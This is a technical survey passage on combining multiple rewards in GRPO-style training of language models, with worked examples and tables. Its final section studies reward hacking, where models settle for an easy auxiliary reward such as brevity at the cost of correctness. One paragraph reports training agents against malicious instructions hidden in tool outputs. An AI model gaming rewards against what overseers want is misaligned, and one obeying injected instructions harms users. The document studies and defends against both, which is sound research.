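Suppose a model has only two parameters, with an accuracy gradient of $(2,-2)$ and a consistency gradient of $(-1,2)$. Adding them gives $(1,0)$, a step that improves accuracy at a rate of 2 and worsens consistency at a rate of 1. MGDA sets $\alpha$ to 0.44 and moves along $(0.32,\,0.24)$, which improves both at a rate of 0.16, so accuracy improves much more slowly than with the summed gradient.

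If the shortest average has zero length, no small step improves every property. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) calls this Pareto stationarity. This condition is weaker than Pareto optimality because a better policy may still exist further away.

Choosing the shortest average also biases MGDA toward short gradients. When two gradients point the same way and one is ten times longer, MGDA puts all its weight on the shorter one. The shorter gradient may belong to a property the model has nearly mastered or to one it has not begun to learn. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) notes that scaling every gradient to the same length removes the bias but also removes the information about which properties have converged. Its method calculates the mixing weights from gradients scaled by each property's loss, then applies those weights to the original gradients.

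MGDA needs a separate gradient for each property, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Each gradient is also estimated from a batch of sampled responses, so a direction that helps every property in the batch may still harm one of them overall.

### Attending to the worst property

Tchebycheff weighting minimises the largest weighted shortfall,

$$\max_k\; w_k\,(z_k-J_k),$$

where $J_k$ is the average score on property $k$ and $z_k$ is a target, such as 100%. It can select policies that no weighted sum would. In the earlier example of three policies, the largest shortfall is 40 percentage points for the balanced policy and 60 for each of the others, so Tchebycheff weighting picks the balanced one. Taken strictly, it pays attention only to the property that is currently worst, so practical versions use a smooth approximation that gives the others some weight.

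Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, found out what happens without such smoothing. They trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles called Countdown, on logic puzzles known as Zebra puzzles, and on ARC, which asks a model to infer a rule from examples. Their starting point was to maximise accuracy on the worst task by solving

$$\max_\theta\;\min_z\;\sum_k z_k\,J_k(\theta),$$

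where the task weights $z_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. For any given model, the inner minimum puts all the weight on the lowest-scoring task. In their run, the weight on one task climbed close to one, stayed there until another task became the worst, and then moved across. Countdown received almost no weight after the early steps. This is an oscillation in the weights, and it left whatever was not currently worst undertrained.

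Their remedy also accounts for how fast each task is improving. A task gains weight if its recent improvement plus $\lambda$ times its reward is low compared with other tasks, so a weak task that is already improving gains less weight than one that is not. The weight update uses actual rewards because GRPO's training objective can be zero whether every response in a group is right or every response is wrong.

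Groups of answers that all receive the same reward also distort the training mixture, because they contribute no gradient. ARC produced many more of these groups than the Zebra puzzles did, so giving ARC more weight did not necessarily give it more influence on training. Ramesh and colleagues therefore kept sampling until each task had its intended share of prompts whose answers received differing rewards.

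With three tasks, the method raised worst-task accuracy at least six percentage points above every baseline without lowering average accuracy. With nine tasks, the setting that most strongly favoured the worst task beat ordinary GRPO by 16 points on that task, but average accuracy fell as $\lambda$ increased.

These tasks had separate prompts, so a trainer could strengthen one by sampling its prompts more often. The same approach could work for robustness, because questions with false captions are separate prompts too. It would transfer less directly to consistency, because every response has both an answer and reasoning, and sampling more responses adds to the training signal for both.

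### Nine methods on the same problems

Lu and Jiang compared nine existing methods on competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. Five were fixed equal weights, dynamic reward weighting, GradNorm, MGDA and smooth Tchebycheff weighting. The sixth was a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weights to enforce minimum scores. The other three were PAMA, which applies a version of MGDA's idea to rewards; Nash-MTL, which treats the choice of update as a bargaining problem; and FAMO, which favours tasks that are improving slowly.

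The main comparison used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, an instruction-tuned version of the same model, and the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Each response could earn three rewards of 1 or 0:

- The accuracy reward required the right final answer.
- The clarity reward required a marked answer and some sign of ordered steps, such as two list items or words like "first" and "then".
- The conciseness reward required a response shorter than the average of all training responses so far.

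None of these measures robustness or reasoning consistency, and a response can earn the clarity reward with reasoning that contradicts its answer.

Lu and Jiang counted a result as interference when one property fell from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another property improved. They chose the 15% threshold because it separated training for accuracy alone from joint training in their data. By this definition, eight of the nine existing methods showed interference on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base and all nine did on the instruction-tuned version, though PAMA only just qualified. The property that fell was accuracy every time. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only fixed equal weights showed interference. All three models learned little with PAMA.

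MGDA did worst on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, where accuracy fell 42 percentage points from its peak, even though the method is designed to avoid such declines. Its bias towards small gradients is one possible reason. Tchebycheff weighting and the Lagrangian method finished with the highest accuracy on that model, at 44%, but produced much longer responses than the other methods. These figures come from single runs.

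To check whether accuracy would have fallen anyway, a separate experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base for each property alone and for all three with equal weights. The experiment was repeated with three random seeds.

| Trained for | Final accuracy | Accuracy lost since its peak (points) | Final clarity | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2.0% | n/a | 3.0% | 989 |
| Accuracy | 53.5% | 5.9 | 89.3% | 505 |
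| Clarity | 13.4% | 34.9 | 94.8% | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0% | 15.3 | 0% | 2 |
| All three | 35.9% | 14.1 | 99.2% | 113 |

Most of the decline therefore came from training for the other properties. Accuracy training alone had already made most responses clear and halved their length. Adding the other two rewards raised clarity by ten points and shortened responses by nearly 400 tokens, but lowered accuracy by about 18 points. The brevity reward keeps favoring shorter responses because its threshold falls as responses get shorter. Some of the conflict may be due to this design, and a consistency reward would not necessarily have the same effect.

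Adding rewards also lowered accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B-Base, from 67% to 51%, and in Ministral-8B, from 74% to 51%, so small size cannot explain the problem. But in Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose from 31% to 80% as responses became shorter. The earlier success of dynamic reward weighting came largely from a model of this same family and size. When Lu and Jiang used that method on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, accuracy fell to the 51% reported above.

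To explain the difference between models, they turn to a condition on the total reward over the whole of training. Let $V$ be the average total reward and $V^*$ its best possible value. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\nabla V\rVert^2\;\geq\;\mu\,(V^*-V)$$

for some positive $\mu$, so that the gradient cannot vanish while the total reward is well below its best. Lu and Jiang prove that $\mu$ is larger when the model already gives the best response a substantial probability, and smaller when the gradients from different tokens cancel out. This fits the invented example, in which a model that almost never produced a right and consistent response settled for consistent but wrong ones. But the theorem gives conditions under which models could differ without identifying which of them separates Qwen3 from Qwen2.5. The condition also concerns only the total reward,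 which can converge while a property declines.

### What the covariance missed

The covariance law correctly flagged one decline in these experiments. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the covariance for "helpfulness" was negative on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness finished four percentage points lower while instruction following gained 19. The conflict came partly from the reward design, because the helpfulness reward counted words, up to a cap of 150, and another reward favoured short responses.

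With equal weights, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on MATH-500 fell from 50% to 36%, although the covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1% of training prompts. Measures of gradient conflict did not detect the fall either, since the gradients for the three properties rarely pointed in opposing directions. Lu and Jiang say the mismatch arises because the covariance law is local and describes only one update.

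That cannot be the whole explanation, because a series of updates that each raised accuracy would not add up to a decline, so some other assumption must also have failed. The idealised update adjusts the responses to each prompt separately, but a real update changes parameters that all prompts share, so learning to be brief on one problem can harm the answer to another. Real steps are also large enough for the neglected terms to matter, and the reported accuracy is measured on test questions the model did not train on. A positive covariance is therefore only weak evidence that a property will not fall.

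### Raising a weight when the covariance is low

Lu and Jiang's own remedy changed between versions of their work. The first version proposed Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), which adjusts the weights to keep each property's covariance near a target chosen by hand. A later version replaced it with COVER, short for Covariance-floor Enforced Reweighting. COVER measures the covariance between each property's reward and the advantage, averages it over recent batches to get $\bar c_k$, and compares that with a target $c_k^*$:

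$$\log w_k\;\leftarrow\;\log w_k+\eta_w\max(0,\;c_k^*-\bar c_k).$$

Here $\eta_w$ sets how fast the weight changes. A weight rises whenever its covariance is below target and never falls, although its share of the total can shrink if other weights rise. If every covariance meets its target, the weights stay fixed. The method needs no separate gradients, so it adds little computation.

COVER did not consistently limit the loss of accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base better than fixed equal weights. In the single-run comparison, accuracy fell four percentage points from its peak with COVER and 14 with equal weights. Across three shorter runs, it fell by an average of 15.7 points with COVER and 14.1 with equal weights. In another set of three-seed averages on this model, COVER's benefit depended on the accuracy target.

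| Accuracy target | Final accuracy | Accuracy lost since its peak (points) | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 35.8% | 14.9 | 33% | 116 |
| 0.15 | 35.1% | 16.5 | 38% | 106 |
| 0.20 | 38.9% | 12.8 | 46% | 118 |
| 0.30 | 38.3% | 11.7 | 61% | 142 |
| 0.40 | 43.5% | 10.1 | 74% | 189 |

The first version of the work used an accuracy target of 0.15, which gave no improvement here. At 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so accuracy's weight rose at every step. A preset schedule that steadily increased this weight would have behaved much the same. Much of the gain may simply come from giving accuracy more weight. Even the best setting ended ten points below accuracy-only training.

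A target that works for one model can also fail for another. A target of 0.10 made no useful difference on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, but it was the only target that reliably helped Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Higher targets did not reliably prevent accuracy from collapsing on the larger model.

A low covariance can have more than one meaning, which is part of the difficulty. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 8% to 90% in 35 steps and then levelled off. Its covariance shrank because most responses were now right, yet COVER kept raising the weight. Under GRPO's formula, the covariance between a reward of 1 or 0 and the advantage cannot exceed 0.5, and it can reach 0.4 only on prompts that the model gets right between 20% and 80% of the time. With a fixed target near that limit, the weight would rise even when the covariance was low because the model was getting most prompts right.

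COVER worked best on properties that declined gradually. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 9.0 points with COVER, compared with 14.1 points without it. COVER did not help with news summaries on XSum, even though it raised the weight on overlap with the reference summaries at every step. Responses shrank from 44 tokens to about four, and their overlap fell from 24% to 5%. Once nearly all responses are equally bad on a property, a larger weight has little variation to reinforce.

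### Choosing data on which the rewards agree

Conflicts can also come from the training examples. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They call a pair reward-consistent if the preferred response scores higher on every property. "Consistent" here means that the rewards agree with each other, not that the reasoning agrees with the answer.

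The covariance law shows why such pairs help. If a model can give only two responses, $a$ and $b$, the covariance between a property's reward and the total reward is

$$\pi(a)\,\pi(b)\,(r_a-r_b)(R_a-R_b),$$

which is positive exactly when the two rewards rank the responses in the same order. Xu and colleagues prove a related result for two existing forms of preference training: adding a second property does not pull the update against the first if and only if the pair is reward-consistent.

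Many ordinary pairs fail this test. Xu and colleagues found that in 60% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, the preferred response was not better on both helpfulness and harmlessness. To see whether this mattered, they took a version of Llama 3 trained to be harmless and trained it further on helpfulness preferences. Harmlessness below is the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely, and helpfulness is how often a judge preferred its responses to those of an earlier model.

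| Further training on | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All the pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only pairs on which the rewards disagree | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Only pairs on which they agree | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Filtering protected harmlessness but gave up most of the gain in helpfulness. To recover it, Xu and colleagues sampled eight new responses for each prompt, scored them and the original two with reward models, and discarded every pair of responses on which the scores disagreed. For each prompt, they kept the remaining pair with the largest difference in helpfulness. The resulting model reached 84.4% on harmlessness and 71.1% on helpfulness. They also trained a model for both properties at once, selecting pairs by the average difference across the two. It reached 96.3% on harmlessness and 77.0% on helpfulness, compared with 56.2% and 71.1% when trained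 on the original data.

A further test removed each of the two selection rules in turn. On HelpSteer2 prompts, the full method scored 84.2% on harmlessness and 62.9% on helpfulness. Without the requirement that the rewards agree, harmlessness fell to 70.0% and helpfulness rose to 69.6%. When pairs were instead chosen at random from those on which the rewards agreed, harmlessness was 86.7% but helpfulness was only 55.0%. Requiring agreement therefore protected harmlessness, the older property, while choosing pairs with a large difference in helpfulness helped the model learn the new one.

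The method depends on the reward models ranking responses correctly. If two of them both score longer responses higher, for example, they will agree on pairs for the wrong reason. Stricter selection also becomes harder as properties are added, because fewer pairs satisfy all of them. Xu and colleagues suggest allowing around 5% to 10% of pairs to conflict, and found that harmlessness could suffer when the share exceeded 20%.

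Applied to accuracy and reasoning consistency, this rule would discard a pair in which one response was correct but inconsistent and the other was wrong but consistent. It would keep a pair in which one response was both correct and consistent and the other was neither. Prompts would drop out of training if neither the model nor another source produced a response that was both correct and consistent. Those may well be the prompts on which the two properties are hardest to combine.

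## How does normalising the rewards affect stability?

GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, a step called normalising. With several rewards, a trainer can add them and normalise the total, or normalise each reward and then add. The order changes how much each reward counts, even if the reward weights stay the same. Six recent methods alter this step or the reward weights to make training more stable, and their results conflict.

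Most of the experiments train open models of eight billion parameters or fewer, rewarding correctness along with brevity, format or readability. None rewards agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer, so any evidence they give about reasoning consistency is indirect.

### What summing first loses

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate the problem with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. The first response earns neither reward. If the second earns one of them, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it earns both, they are 0 and 2. A response that satisfies both properties should receive stronger reinforcement. But GRPO applies its formula to the total reward, $A_i=(R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R))/\mathrm{std}(R)$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Both pairs of totals give advantages of about −0.71 and +0.71. (These figures use the sample standard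 deviation, which divides by $G-1$. The earlier examples divided by $G$, which would give −1 and +1 here.)

Liu and colleagues, who worked at NVIDIA, propose Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which normalises each property's reward, $r_{k,i}$, before adding:

$$A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}.$$

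With equal weights of 1, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of 0.71 in size. Totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41, because the better response gains 0.71 from each reward. A final step normalises the results again over the whole batch of prompts:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The advantages in each group already average zero, so this step amounts to dividing the whole batch by one number. It stops updates from growing as a trainer adds rewards, and it preserves the two-to-one ratio in the example. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without it.

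The batch step can also enlarge updates. If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, that group's advantages are all zero, which lowers the batch's standard deviation. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* derives the size of this effect for a single reward. If only a quarter of the groups have varying rewards, the step doubles those groups' advantages.

Normalising each reward before adding them recovers less information than Liu and colleagues suggest. They consider three responses that each earn exactly one of two rewards, so every total is 1 and the model learns nothing from the group under GRPO. With equal weights, GDPO would also give these responses zero advantage, not the non-zero advantages they expect, because a response that scores above average on one property scores equally far below average on the other, and the two values cancel. In the earlier group of four responses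 to the curtain question, the right answer with contradictory reasoning and the wrong answer with consistent reasoning also still tie at zero. GDPO can break such a tie only if one reward varies more than the other within the group.

### GDPO against GRPO

In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for a correct answer and another for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, sampling 16 responses per problem. The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, learned to stay within the limit in about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness began to decline again under GRPO and the longest responses grew sharply, while under GDPO correctness kept rising and the longest responses kept shrinking.

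On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, this model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after training with GRPO and 29.4% after training with GDPO. GDPO therefore almost preserved the model's accuracy, while cutting the share of responses over the limit from 91.5% to 6.5%. The 2024 competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between the methods is about two problems, although Liu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each.

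The two larger models lost AIME accuracy with both GRPO and GDPO, but less with GDPO. DeepSeek-R1-7B fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with GDPO. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and to 56.9% with GDPO. On the other four tests, GRPO scored slightly higher in four of the eight comparisons for these models.

In another task, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 1 or 0. Over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO.

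A simpler remedy is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1. In the tool-calling task, this variant reached 29.3% accuracy, but its rate of correct formatting fell from 4.7% before training to 0%. One plausible reason is that, without the division, groups whose responses differ in correctness produce much larger advantages than groups whose responses differ only in format, so format has little influence on the update.

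Liu and colleagues also combined three rewards in programming tasks: for passing tests, staying within the length limit and running without errors. GDPO roughly matched GRPO's pass rates, with fewer programs that produced errors and fewer overlong responses.

### Putting correctness first

Many developers would accept some long responses in exchange for more correct answers. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of prioritising accuracy when training DeepSeek-R1-7B: lowering the weight on the length reward, and gating, which here meant giving the length reward only if the answer was correct. The table shows AIME accuracy, with the share of responses over the length limit in brackets.

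| Length reward paid for | Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any short response | 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| | 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) |
| | 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) |
| | 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) |
| Short, correct responses | 1 | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| | 0.25 | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the length limit. Even at 0.25, the model exceeded it less than 5% of the time, compared with 85.6% before training. The length reward is so much easier to earn than the correctness reward that the model earns it even when its weight is small.

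Gating had a larger effect, because short wrong answers no longer received any reward. With GDPO, gating raised AIME accuracy above the 55.4% the model had before training. The weights also became more useful, because lowering them now produced a clear increase in long responses.

The choice of reward sometimes mattered more than the choice of normalisation. Averaged over five mathematics tests, gated GRPO with a weight of 0.25 reached 70.6%, ahead of ungated GDPO at any weight and close to gated GDPO at 71.2%. However, about a fifth of the gated GRPO responses exceeded the limit.

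### Other ways to scale the rewards

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed normalising each reward separately in *MO-GRPO*, four months before GDPO and without its batch step. They were concerned about rewards on different scales. They prove that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 would have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the first would have little effect on training. Normalising them separately makes both correlations 0.71.

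The MO-GRPO paper tests the method on translation into Japanese, with rewards for accuracy and readability. Under GRPO, the Japanese model Sarashina became more readable but less accurate. Under MO-GRPO it improved on both, and a judge preferred its translations to the original model's 76.8% of the time, compared with 66.0% for GRPO. MO-GRPO also prevented a collapse in which another model often stopped writing in the target language. Scaling factors fixed before training worked nearly as well, which suggests that a sensible scale matters more than recalculating it for every group.

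Balancing the rewards can also leave the model with little improvement on either one when they conflict. In another test, Ichihara and colleagues paired a reward model that tends to prefer long responses with a reward for matching a reference length, and MO-GRPO barely changed either score. They regard this as the right outcome when goals conflict.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, normalise each reward and then weight it by its standard deviation in the group, $\sigma_k$. If $A_{k,i}$ is the normalised reward for property $k$, the advantage is

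$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k\,A_{k,i}}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k}.$$

DVAO multiplies each normalised reward by its standard deviation, $\sigma_k$, to favour rewards that still distinguish between responses. But this cancels the earlier division by $\sigma_k$, so the numerator is the weighted total minus its mean, as in GRPO. The denominator is the sum of the separate rewards' standard deviations, whereas GRPO uses the standard deviation of their total. The sum is never smaller, so DVAO's advantages are never larger in magnitude than GRPO's.

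*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps GRPO's numerator, but divides it by $\sqrt{\sum_{l,m}\rho_{lm}}$, where $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards $l$ and $m$ in the group. Rewards that largely repeat each other therefore produce smaller advantages. Within a group, the update direction is the same as under GRPO, so any benefit must come from the size of the updates and each group's relative weight.

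DVAO and CorrGRPO both bring back the loss of information that motivated GDPO. Each gives reward totals of 0 and 1 the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, with a magnitude of 0.71 for DVAO and 0.5 for CorrGRPO. Yet the 7B Qwen2.5-Coder solved 24.1% of held-out LeetCode problems after training with CorrGRPO, compared with 16.2% for GDPO and 15.8% for GRPO. This suggests that the loss of information is not the main obstacle in this task.

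Hu and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing robustness. They trained agents to complete a user's task despite malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, then tested the agents on InjecAgent, a separate set of attacks. The attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B before training, 13.5% after training with GRPO and 6.2% after training with CorrGRPO. The comparison did not include GDPO.

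The other two methods adjust the weights as training proceeds. *SAW* addresses a weakness of normalising each reward separately. When nearly all responses score well on a property, normalising inflates the small differences that remain. In one worked example, fluctuations of 0.05 in a nearly mastered reward become values of 1.41, enough to reverse the ranking of two responses. Stage-aware weighting multiplies each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across the batch divided by the mean. For a yes-or-no reward that the model earns with probability $p$, this is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, or about 10 when $p$ is 1% and 0.33 when $p$ is 90%. Adding the weighting to GDPO raised a small model's summary scores from 18.80 to 19.07 out of 20 and increased training time by less than 3%. The experiments used at most two rewards at once.

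Saturation-aware reweighting, the method in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiplies each reward's weight by $(1-s_k)^\gamma$. Here $s_k$ is the reward's average as a share of its possible range, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weight falls as the reward nears its maximum.

An invented group of eight responses shows how the methods differ. Three responses are right and consistent, one is right but contradicts its reasoning, and four are consistent but wrong. Half the answers are right, and one response is inconsistent. The table gives the advantages with equal starting weights, before any batch step. The standard deviations divide by $G$. The last two rows assume that the rest of the batch has the same success rates.

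| Method | Right, consistent | Right, contradictory | Wrong, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| GDPO or MO-GRPO | +1.38 | −1.65 | −0.62 |
| DVAO | +0.75 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| CorrGRPO | +0.56 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| GDPO with stage-aware weighting | +1.66 | 0 | −1.24 |
| Saturation-aware reweighting, $\gamma=0.75$ | +0.67 | +0.04 | −0.52 |

GDPO discourages the contradictory response more than twice as strongly as a wrong one. Stage-aware weighting neither discourages nor reinforces it, and saturation-aware reweighting very slightly reinforces it. These differences result from how rare the fault happened to be, though an overseer might defend any of them as a deliberate choice.

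The methods differ because a reward can vary little either when nearly every response earns it or when almost none does. DVAO gives the reward little weight in both cases. Stage-aware and saturation-aware weighting reduce its weight only when nearly every response earns it. GDPO gives it full weight in both cases, provided that at least one response in the group earns a different reward from the rest.

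### Results that conflict

Liu and colleagues present GDPO as the more stable method, but Jiang and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for correctness and brevity and measured its average accuracy on five tests. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 39.0% with summed rewards and to 42.2% with DVAO, but fell to 13.4% with GDPO. With GDPO, the eight-billion-parameter version's accuracy also fell, from 33.3% to 14.7%, while almost all its responses met the length limit. Training seems to have favoured brevity, the easier reward, over correctness.

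GDPO's batch step may have contributed. When Jiang and colleagues normalised each reward separately without that step, the smaller model reached 38.8%. In tool use, however, accuracy was higher with the batch step. Qwen2.5-7B reached 60.1% with GDPO but only 44.3% without the step, below its starting accuracy of 47.8%.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* reports a third team's comparison, which used a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The length reward began to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests, with standard deviations over two or three runs.

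| Method | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 508 |
| Stage-aware weighting | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| Saturation-aware reweighting | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

GDPO and DVAO performed similarly here, and neither came close to the collapse that Jiang and colleagues saw with GDPO. Both lost accuracy, especially on AIME, where GDPO fell from 50.0% to 22.2%. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with a similar model, GDPO lost only 2.3 points. Their length reward was much more lenient, which may explain much of the difference, but they also allowed longer responses during testing. The two methods that kept the most accuracy also wrote longer responses, so part of their advantage came from being less brief.

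### Priorities and faulty scores

Normalising makes rewards comparable in size, but that doesn't mean the properties are equally important. Ichihara and colleagues caution against equal weights when goals differ in priority, as safety and style might, or when some reward models are less reliable than others. When each reward is normalised separately, doubling one to give it priority has no effect, because its standard deviation doubles too. The trainer has to weight the normalised value instead.

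A well-chosen weight does not guarantee a minimum score on each property. Saturation-aware reweighting, for example, puts less weight on a property once the model does well on it, and does not prevent a later decline. Faithful GRPO normalises each reward separately but also sets required minimum scores.

Normalisation also treats faulty scores the same way as valid ones. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* reports a test in which about 30% of length rewards were set to zero regardless of the response's length. With intact rewards, training had raised a three-billion-parameter model's correctness by 10 to 12 percentage points. With the faulty rewards, correctness was 5.9 points lower under GDPO and 10.2 points lower under DVAO, which erased nearly all of DVAO's gain. It was 2.1 to 2.7 points lower under stage-aware and saturation-aware weighting. These figures come from single runs. When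 only 10% of the rewards were faulty, correctness fell by no more than half a point under any method.

Mistakes by a consistency judge could do similar damage. In the invented group of eight, the judge flagged one response as contradictory. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison with human annotators, about one flag in five was wrong. If this flag was also wrong, GDPO would discourage a correct, consistent response more strongly than any of the wrong answers. The risk grows as training makes real contradictions rarer, because a larger share of the judge's flags will be wrong if it keeps flagging the same share of consistent responses by mistake.

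## Do models settle for the easiest reward?

In several of the experiments so far, models learned to write short responses and became less accurate. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that this tends to happen when a trainer treats two rewards alike and one is easier to earn. Their evidence is a proof about a simplified form of GRPO and experiments on open models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. Correctness is always the primary reward. The auxiliary rewards are artificial ones for brevity, speed and two useless behaviours, so the results are only indirect evidence about robustness and reasoning consistency.

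### An easy reward and a hard one

In the simplified setting, a policy responds to a single prompt by choosing one of three actions. The auxiliary action, such as writing a bare guess, always earns the auxiliary reward. The primary action, such as working through the problem, earns the primary reward less reliably. The third action earns nothing.

With probability $\eta$, either action earns both rewards. Otherwise, the auxiliary action earns only the auxiliary reward, while the primary action earns only the primary reward with probability $\rho$ and nothing with probability $1-\rho$. The table uses $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$.

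| Action | Both rewards | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither | Average sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 1.10 |
| Primary | 10% | 0% | 81% | 9% | 1.01 |
| Third | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Let $f(a,b)$ be the total reward for a primary score of $a$ and an auxiliary score of $b$. The rule for combining the scores is symmetric if swapping them never changes the total, so that $f(a,b) = f(b,a)$. Adding them with equal weights is the simplest example. The theorem covers symmetric rules that give a higher total for earning one reward than for earning none, and at least as high a total for earning both as for earning one.

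Under such a rule, the two actions do equally well whenever they earn both rewards. In the remaining cases the auxiliary action always earns one reward, and the primary action earns one only with probability $\rho$. Because the rule pays the same for either reward alone, the auxiliary action's average total is higher by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,[f(1,0)-f(0,0)],$$

which is positive unless $\eta$ or $\rho$ equals 1.

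GRPO trains on advantages rather than raw rewards, but the auxiliary action has the higher average of both. This is because raising one response's reward while the rest of its group stays the same never lowers its advantage. As the auxiliary action becomes more probable, it appears more often in later groups, so training reinforces it more often. Li and colleagues prove that its probability approaches 1 from any starting point.

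The auxiliary action can be slow to take over. In one calculation, using the values in the table, the policy starts at 45% primary, 5% auxiliary and 50% neither. The primary action becomes more likely at first, because it is common and earns more than doing neither. The auxiliary action eventually overtakes it and reaches 99% after 10,235 updates. With other values, the takeover needs a million updates. The theorem therefore shows where training eventually leads, but not that a real run of a few hundred steps will get there.

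The optimisation in this example worked correctly, since 1.10 is more than 1.01. Whether choosing the auxiliary action counts as reward hacking depends on what the overseer wanted. If only correctness matters, it is hacking whenever $\rho$ is above zero. If the overseer values the primary reward at $w_P$ and the auxiliary one at $w_A$, it is hacking when $\rho w_P > w_A$. If the overseer values both equally, the auxiliary action is the better choice, so choosing it isn't hacking. If the overseer values the primary reward at 0.9 and the auxiliary one at 0.1, it is hacking, because the primary action is worth 0.83 on average and the auxiliary action only 0.19.

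### Why a small weight may not help

The obvious remedy is to give the auxiliary reward a smaller weight, $w$. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo this. Suppose that none of the eight responses in a group is correct and two are short. Those two earn $w$ and the other six earn 0, so the mean is $0.25w$ and the standard deviation is about $0.433w$. Each short response has an advantage of

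$$\frac{w-0.25w}{0.433w}\approx 1.73,$$

whether $w$ is 0.1 or 1. The weight affects the advantages only if correctness also varies within the group, as in the lower half of this table.

| Group of eight | Weight on brevity | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None correct, two short | 1 | n/a | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| | 0.1 | n/a | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One correct, two short | 1 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
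| | 0.1 | +2.62 | −0.15 | −0.46 |

Groups without a correct response can be very common early in training. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered only 4.9% of Li and colleagues' held-out mathematics problems correctly. If every problem were equally hard, two-thirds of its groups of eight responses would contain no correct answer, and the share is larger when difficulty varies.

Li and colleagues also calculated how small the weight had to be in the simplified setting, assuming that no response could earn both rewards. With $\rho=0.9$, any weight below the primary weight was enough. With $\rho=0.5$, it had to be below about half or below 0.29 of the primary weight, depending on the starting policy. With $\rho=0.2$, even one-thousandth of the primary weight failed. There may therefore be no single weight that is safe for every problem in a training set that mixes easy and hard ones.

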